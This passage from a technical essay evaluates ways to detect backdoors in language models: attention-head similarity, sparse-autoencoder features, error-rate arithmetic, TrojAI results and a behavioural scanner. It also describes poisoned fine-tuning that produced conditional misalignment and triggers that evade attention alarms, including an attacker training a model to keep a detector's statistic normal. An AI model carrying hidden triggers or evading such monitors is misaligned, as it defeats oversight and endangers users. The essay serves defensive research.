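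Replacing the hidden state at the last trigger token, in any single layer, removed about 95% or more of the effect, so almost all of the signal passes through that position once it gets there. The feedforward block in the last layer made the largest single contribution, with a recovery of 62%. A feedforward block has no attention map, so comparing heads cannot detect its part in the attack.

The two studies agree only partly on the later heads. Both point to attention in layer 17, which recovered 22% in the follow-up, though with large variation between prompts. The earlier study also found strong French heads in layers 27 and 30, but attention there accounted for little in the follow-up. The studies used different untriggered prompts and output measures, so which heads are listed as "trigger heads" depends partly on the test.

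### Detecting the trigger and controlling the answer

In September 2026, the same group at Inria, a French research institute, separated these two roles directly. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a list of activations x from a few directions out of a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σ_j h_j d_j

Each direction d_j is called a feature, and h_j is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given token. The constant b is the same for every input.

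The researchers looked for features that are active at the end of a trigger but not on requests for translation or on ordinary training text. They scored each feature by F1, which combines precision (the share of its activations that fall on triggered prompts) with recall (the share of triggered prompts on which it is active):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score of 1 means perfect detection. They then tested whether the features control the model's behavior by removing features from triggered runs and adding a feature to runs without a trigger.

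In layer 15 of the 8B model, one feature from an autoencoder for the attention output detected the French trigger with an F1 of 1.0. Yet adding features from that autoencoder produced French in at most 1% of untriggered prompts, and removing them did not weaken the trigger. Features of the hidden state had almost the same F1, 0.9989, but adding one of them produced French in 89% of untriggered prompts, and removing the selected ones reduced French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%.

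Attention may still matter to this backdoor even though intervening on the attention features failed. Earlier heads have already written the trigger signal into the hidden state by layer 15, so removing a later copy should change little. The result shows that the trigger can be perfectly detectable in a part of the model that isn't a useful place to intervene.

Removing hidden-state features in layer 15 reduced German output on triggered prompts from 92% to 0%, but in a search across layers, adding a single feature never produced German more than 1% of the time. The trigger's effect therefore depends on these features, but no single one can replace the trigger. In the last layer, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations occurred on triggered prompts. Removing the selected features in that layer did not stop the language switch. Antoun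 and colleagues interpret such features as traces of a language selection that has already happened in the model.

Similarity between heads could be a trace of the trigger that doesn't influence the model's answer. It could still be used to detect the trigger. But Jin and colleagues also use similarity to choose which heads to retrain, and that requires the heads to influence the answer.

All these results concern a harmless switch of language, which relies on an ability the model already has. A backdoor that relies on a different ability may use different layers and positions. In the experiments above, the researchers also knew the trigger and enriched the autoencoders' training data with it.

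### The control that the repair lacks

Jin and colleagues' alignment greatly reduced attack success, but they applied it only to heads that their score had marked as suspicious. Testing whether similarity identifies the right heads would require applying the same alignment to other heads.

Jin and colleagues' method could run on three groups of equal size:

- the suspicious heads, as in the original method
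- heads drawn at random from the same layers, leaving out the safe heads that supply the target map
- heads with the same importance scores as the suspicious ones but no close match in their layer

Heads whose closest match has a cosine below 0.57 would suit the last group, since the published score never flags them. There may be few of these, because sink and diagonal heads are so common.

Everything else has to stay the same, including the target map, the number of training steps and the clean examples. Each group should also get the very low learning rate that Jin and colleagues reserve for suspicious heads in the second stage. Otherwise the original group would have an advantage unrelated to which heads it contains. The dissimilar heads may start further from the target map, in which case alignment would change them more. The investigator should therefore report how far the maps moved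 and compare repairs that moved them by similar amounts.

| Which repair reduces attack success most? | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Suspicious heads, by a clear margin | Similarity helps to find heads that the attack needs |
| Suspicious and important but dissimilar heads, about equally | Importance identifies the heads, and similarity adds little |
| All three about equally | Forcing many heads towards an average map weakens the backdoor, whichever heads they are |
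| Important but dissimilar heads | Similarity directs the repair to the wrong heads |

One random group is not enough, because it might contain heads that the attack needs. If the investigator repeats the repair with 19 random groups and repairing the suspicious heads works better than repairing any of them, the chance of getting that result by luck is 1 in 20, or 1 in 100 with 99 groups.

Switching off or swapping heads should count as a successful repair only if the model then answers the triggered prompt properly, rather than merely omitting the attacker's exact words. Accuracy on clean prompts matters too, since a repair that ruins the model also stops the attack.

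## How often would a similarity alarm be wrong?

A laboratory with one suspicious model can train clean copies of it for comparison, but someone screening thousands of models from a public repository can't do that for each one and has to know how far to trust an alarm. That depends on the detector's error rates and on how many of the models have a backdoor.

### One backdoored model in a hundred

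Let r be the share of models that have a backdoor, t the share of those that the detector flags, and f the false-positive rate, here the share of clean models that it flags. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged model has a backdoor:

P(backdoor | flag) = r·t / ( r·t + (1 − r)·f )

Nobody appears to have published t and f for head similarity. The nearest substitute is the hijacking study by Lyu and colleagues, who counted the models in which the trigger takes over at least one head. Among BERT models trained on IMDB reviews, 91.87% of backdoored models and 7.78% of clean ones had such a head.

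Suppose one model in a hundred has a backdoor and someone screens 10,000 models. At the IMDB rates, the detector flags 92 of the 100 backdoored models and 770 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 92 of the 862 flagged models, or 11%, have a backdoor. The table gives this probability for all five data sets and three values of r.

| Data set | 1 in 100 backdoored | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
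| IMDB (BERT) | 11% | 57% | 92% |
| Yelp (BERT) | 24% | 77% | 97% |
| SST-2 (BERT) | 7% | 45% | 88% |
| MNIST (vision) | 1.5% | 14% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 (vision) | 5% | 38% | 85% |

The last column matches the study, where half of the models had a backdoor. The detector is equally good in all three columns. Nobody knows what share of models in public repositories have a backdoor. If it is one in a thousand, the IMDB figure drops to 1.2%.

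The Yelp figure looks best, but it rests on only three false alarms among 100 clean models, so the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%. The chance that a flag is right, estimated at 24%, could then be anywhere from 60% down to 10%. If one model in a hundred is backdoored and the detector catches 90% of those, the false-positive rate must be below about 0.9% for at least half of flags to be right, and all five measured rates are higher.

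These rates also depend on the investigator already knowing the trigger, because Lyu and colleagues inserted the real one. Someone who doesn't know it has to try many candidates, and each one is another chance for a false alarm on a clean model. Lyu and colleagues' detector for unknown triggers, which first searches for words that control the answer, correctly classified 97% of the IMDB models. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, the rates of false alarms and missed backdoors add up to 6%. If each rate were 3% and one model in a hundred were backdoored, 25% of flagged models would be backdoored. If all the errors were false alarms, 14% would be.

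The alarm that Jin and colleagues propose is applied to each prompt, so the relevant base rate is the share of prompts that contain a trigger. That share is probably tiny. Suppose an attacker uses the trigger in one prompt out of 100,000, and the alarm always catches it but also goes off on 1% of clean prompts. There would be about 1,000 false alarms for every real one. If the errors are independent, a clean model would also almost certainly set off the alarm at least once in its first 1,000 prompts, so a single alarm would be no reason to treat the whole model as backdoored.

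### Natural trojans

Work on attention sinks and repeated words suggests that ordinary text can make heads alike. A natural trojan is harder for a detector to handle because the weakness is real, even though nobody planted it. In the final report of the TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues describe a model that associates cows with grassy backgrounds. They also imagine a model that sorts aerial photographs and has learned that schools tend to have football pitches. It may mistake a military base with a pitch for a school, and an opponent who knew this could build a pitch to fool it.

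To find clean models that many detectors get wrong, the programme's test teams took each research team's best detector in every round and counted how many of these detectors misjudged each clean model. In most rounds, at least half of the detectors misjudged the same 4 to 14% of the clean models. Checking one detector with another adds little when both misjudge the same models instead of making independent mistakes.

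The testers couldn't find a single cause for these shared mistakes. In some rounds, the models involved had gone through more adversarial training, which exposes a model to deliberately altered inputs to make it more robust. In one round, half of them had been trained on the same one of eleven possible data sets, a collection of grocery reviews. But many models with the same features didn't lead to these mistakes, and neither pattern appeared in every round.

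Some of these models might contain natural trojans, so the testers also searched for such weaknesses directly. They used an optimizer to design small patches that would make traffic-sign models misclassify a sign. Clean models did have weak spots. But after the testers excluded patches that reproduced a planted trigger, no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses did not distort the programme's results.

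I would not apply that conclusion to text. In the hijacking study, many clean text models had a natural word or phrase that changed more than 90% of their answers, while some of the backdoors that Li and colleagues planted worked only about half the time. A high success rate makes a planted trigger more likely, but the success rates of natural and planted triggers overlap. Reese and colleagues found very little research on natural trojans in language models, so nobody can say how common these trojans are.

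### Detectors that learn the test collection

Error rates from one collection of models may not hold for another. The TrojAI testers took detectors from three rounds of image classification, held between August 2020 and February 2021, and ran each round's detectors on the models from the other two. Several detectors that did well in their own round did poorly in the others, even though the task was the same and the models came from the same programme. One group's detectors did become more general from round to round.

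The testers also found overfitting within a round. Three early submissions from one group were very accurate on their training models but poor on models outside the training set. The group's next submission was less accurate on the training models and more accurate on the others.

A similarity alarm could fail in the same way. Suppose that all the backdoored models in a test have been briefly fine-tuned, while all the clean ones are unmodified downloads. A threshold that separates the two groups might then be detecting fine-tuning. If so, it would flag every harmlessly fine-tuned model in a repository. The similarity figures that Jin and colleagues published cover only one base model, so they do not rule this out.

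### A trigger that nobody designed

Fine-tuning can also produce conditional behaviour that looks like a backdoor even when nobody chose a trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a set of recipes. Fish recipes made up 20% of the set, and every one contained a poisonous ingredient. The other recipes were harmless.

The researchers then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with cooking and counted misaligned answers, such as dangerous advice. The model gave none in response to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but when the remark was about a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The rate was zero across the ordinary versions of all eight test questions, so the model would have passed a standard safety test.

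In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were code with security holes and the rest were normal, helpful conversations. When an instruction told the model to format its answer as Python code, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned. Without that instruction, the rate stayed below 0.4%, even in models trained on 90% insecure code. Further training on as many as 10,000 good conversations did not remove the misalignment.

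The researchers put the harmful examples in the training data themselves, so the data was not ordinary, and they call their set-up small-scale and artificial. But they did not have to design a trigger, because the harmful examples had something in common that the model learned to treat as a cue. A developer who accidentally includes a batch of bad data from a single source could get the same result.

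Nobody has measured head similarity in these models. Jin and colleagues expect heads to converge on a cue that almost determines the answer, but the fishing-trip cue leads to a bad answer only one time in twelve. A similarity alarm might therefore not go off. GPT-4o's weights are not public, but other researchers could test this on DeepSeek-V3.1, which has public weights and in which Dubiński and colleagues found a similar effect.

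### Is it a mistake to flag such a model?

Flagging the fish-recipe model is a false positive if the aim is to find planted behaviour, but a useful discovery if the aim is to decide whether the model is safe to release. Microsoft writes that harmless failures in building a model can also produce backdoor-like behaviour, and Reese and colleagues found that some methods for detecting backdoors help to find ordinary safety flaws.

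The answer changes the error rate considerably. Of the 862 models flagged in the IMDB calculation, 92 are backdoored and 770 are clean. Suppose that a fifth of the clean ones (an invented figure) have a natural trojan that matters in practice. Then 154 clean models also deserve attention, and the share of flags that are justified rises from 11% to 29%. The other 616 flags are mistakes on either definition, because those models have neither a backdoor nor a natural trojan that matters in practice.

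Some developers, by contrast, deliberately plant a secret phrase in a model as a fingerprint, so that they can later prove that a copy is theirs. An alarm that finds the phrase has correctly detected something planted, but there is no attack. Anyone who publishes a false-positive rate for a similarity alarm should therefore count natural trojans and fingerprints separately from models with no conditional behaviour.

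### Backdoors that the alarm would miss

A detector that looks for concentrated attention can miss a trigger that is spread over the whole input. *TCAP* (2026) works this out for models that take images as well as text, using the entropy of a head's attention. A head that divides its attention evenly among k tokens has an entropy of

H = log₂ k

If the trigger is a patch that covers four image tokens, a head that attends only to the patch has an entropy of 2 bits. If the trigger is a faint pattern across all 256 tokens of an image, a head can pick it up by attending to everything. Its entropy is then 8 bits, the highest possible value, so there is no drop to detect. This reasoning applies to an idealized head that attends only to what helps it recognize the trigger.

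Comparing heads might still catch such a trigger, but the heads need not attend to the same parts of it. If any four words of an eight-word trigger are enough to identify it, one head can attend to the first four and another to the last four, and their cosine similarity is 0. *TCAP* also reports that triggers make heads in the deeper layers diverge in how they allocate attention. An alarm that goes off only when heads converge could miss such a change, although that result is for image-and-text models and is not a measurement of cosine similarity.

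Other triggers have no fixed words. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model quote the villain, Voldemort, when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when the user only mentions the books. Another backdoor in the paper slants the model's answers politically only if users say that they work for the federal government and ask for a policy position. The heads that detect these two conditions may attend to different parts of the prompt, and the slanted answer may still depend on many details of the question. In that case, no small group of tokens would attract all the heads.

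An attacker who knows which statistic a defender relies on may also train the model to keep that statistic normal.

The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. If one model in a hundred is backdoored and none of the test prompts activates the backdoor, a model that passes still has about a 1% probability of having one. At the IMDB rates, that probability falls to 0.09%, again assuming that the tester used the real trigger.

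### A scanner that tests behaviour

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe in detail, also uses attention, but it doesn't base its verdict on attention. It first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, with 510 different settings for choosing words. Backdoored models often respond by reproducing the data that poisoned them, trigger included. The scanner collects fragments that recur in these outputs and ranks them by three signs:

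- the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the fragment
- the model becomes more certain about what to write next
- the output differs from what the model writes without the fragment

Finally, it adds each of the ten best candidate phrases to the start of ordinary prompts and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. Attention helps to choose the candidates, but a model fails the test only if a phrase visibly changes its behaviour.

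The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Forty-one had a backdoor that always produces the same output, and the scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%. The other six write insecure code when the trigger is present, and the scanner found a phrase that triggered this behavior in five. One of the five phrases was a scrap of code that looked nothing like the real trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as a loose variant of the trigger, but a scrap of code might make a clean model write less secure code too. Testing the phrase on a clean model would show whether it does.

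The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Microsoft describes the false-positive rate as low, but 13 models are too few to show that. A detector that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13. If one model in a hundred had a backdoor, only about 4% of the models that detector flagged would have one. To show with 95% confidence that at least half of the flags would be right under the same assumption, Microsoft would need to test about 340 clean models without a false alarm.

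Microsoft acknowledges other limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check models available only through an online service. It works best on backdoors with a fixed output, may miss fingerprints, and has not been tried on models that handle images. Bullwinkel and colleagues say they mainly studied fixed triggers, not ones that vary with the context.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested one part of the approach on their Harry Potter backdoor, which has such a variable trigger. They let the model write freely 512 times and found only one text related to the planted behaviour, a question about the title of the fourth book that would not have activated the backdoor. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, by contrast, the trigger appeared in 42 to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model and the backdoor.

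This tested only whether the model reproduces its poisoned data, not the whole scanner. The two sets of models also differed in ways that probably matter. Half of Bullwinkel and colleagues' training examples for the fixed-output backdoor contained the same trigger phrase, while only about 5% of the Harry Potter model's examples contained a trigger, with no set phrase to memorize. Still, the result suggests that the scanner's 88% detection rate would not carry over to triggers that depend on meaning.

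Their own method trains a reference model to imitate the suspicious model on harmless text, then looks for prompts on which the two models' internal values differ. It ranked the Harry Potter question second among the 512 texts. The number 13427, which has nothing to do with the backdoor, ranked first, so a person still has to read the list.

### What to do after an alarm

A reviewer who knows only that the alarm went off can conclude that many heads attended alike on that prompt, compared with the models or prompts used to set the threshold. That is a reason to investigate, but not to accuse the model's supplier or start the automatic retraining that Jin and colleagues suggest, which would also alter the evidence. The reviewer should first save the prompt and an untouched copy of the weights.

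The next step is to check whether the similarity is related to a trigger. If a clean relative of the model shows the same similarity on the prompt, or if the similarity disappears along with the attention sink, the alarm was probably false. Otherwise, the reviewer can replace parts of the prompt with harmless text of the same length until only the words that cause the similarity are left.

Those words then need a behavioural test like the scanner's. The reviewer puts them in front of many unrelated requests to both the suspicious model and its clean relative, and reads the answers. If a phrase changes both models' answers, it is probably a natural trojan or works as an instruction. If it changes only the suspicious model's answers, that model's particular training is responsible.

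A good second test changes the probabilities considerably. Suppose it flags 90% of real backdoors and wrongly flags 2% of clean models. An IMDB model with an 11% chance of having a backdoor after the first alarm would have an 84% chance if the second test also flagged it. This assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently, and the TrojAI results are a reason not to take that for granted. A test of the model's behaviour is less likely to share the alarm's mistakes than another attention score is.

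Even if the phrase changes the answers, the similar heads may not be the ones to repair. Antoun and colleagues found that part of a model can detect a trigger without controlling the response, so the reviewer also needs to run the ablation and patching tests on those heads.

These checks can't establish intent. Haselhorst and colleagues make this point about Alibaba's Qwen2.5, whose internal values on politically sensitive Chinese topics changed markedly between the base model and the chat model. Comparing the two versions doesn't show whether the change came from deliberate censorship or some other effect of the training in between. The best evidence would be the training data. If a rare phrase appears with the same response in hundreds of otherwise unrelated examples, it is hard to explain as an accident. Without access to the data, the reviewer can report the phrase and its effect, but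 not who is responsible for it.
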